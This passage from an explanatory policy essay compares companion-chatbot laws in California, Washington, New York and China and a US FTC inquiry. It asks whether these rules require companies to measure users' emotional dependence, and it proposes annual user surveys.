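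California's newer law, SB 1119, is named after Adam. In *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) reports that the law requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources as well as the time limits and parental alerts. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. OpenAI supported the law. Lecher mentions no duty to measure dependence.

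Washington's law addresses dependence more directly by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from using manipulative techniques on minors. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists examples, such as excessive praise, simulated loneliness when the user wants to leave, and replies designed to promote isolation from family or friends. An inspector could check for most of these by testing the chatbot, without knowing whether a particular child was dependent. That makes the rule easier to enforce than one based on users' states of mind.

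The New York State Senate bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) would go further for minors, banning flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. It would also ban features that use what a minor said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier. This 12-hour limit might weaken attachment, but read literally, it could also stop a chatbot from connecting a goodbye letter with a suicidal remark from the week before.

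China's measures come closest to requiring companies to look for dependence. An earlier draft told providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The final text, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), does not explicitly require this. A provider that discovers signs of overdependence must prominently remind the user that the content is AI-generated, so a provider that doesn't look might never have to send a reminder. But providers must also be able to warn users about overdependence, which would be difficult without some form of detection. They must assess safety before launching a service and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The topics listed for these assessments include hours of use and the handling of emergencies, but not the number of dependent users.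 The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), equal to two days of New York's maximum penalty, although regulators can also shut a service down.

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared China's draft rules with the laws in New York and California and found that they differ over user autonomy. The American laws let users decide what form a relationship with an AI takes and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable. Washington's law fits that contrast less well, since it protects minors from emotional manipulation even when nobody is suicidal.

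In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they measure and monitor their chatbots' negative impacts, particularly on children, before and after release. The orders were part of a study with no specific enforcement purpose. The companies' answers could show whether they track dependence, but the orders don't require them to start doing so.

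A company could therefore comply fully with SB 243 without knowing anything about Ruth's friendships. Requiring companies to count dependent users would also cause problems, because no test for dependence is reliable enough yet and companies might scan more private chats. Lawmakers could instead require large companion apps to survey a random sample of willing users every year, including people who have quit. The survey could ask about sleep, friends and failed attempts to cut down, and the company would publish the results and the response rate. The survey would miss some people who didn't want to answer, but it wouldn't require anyone to read users' private chats.
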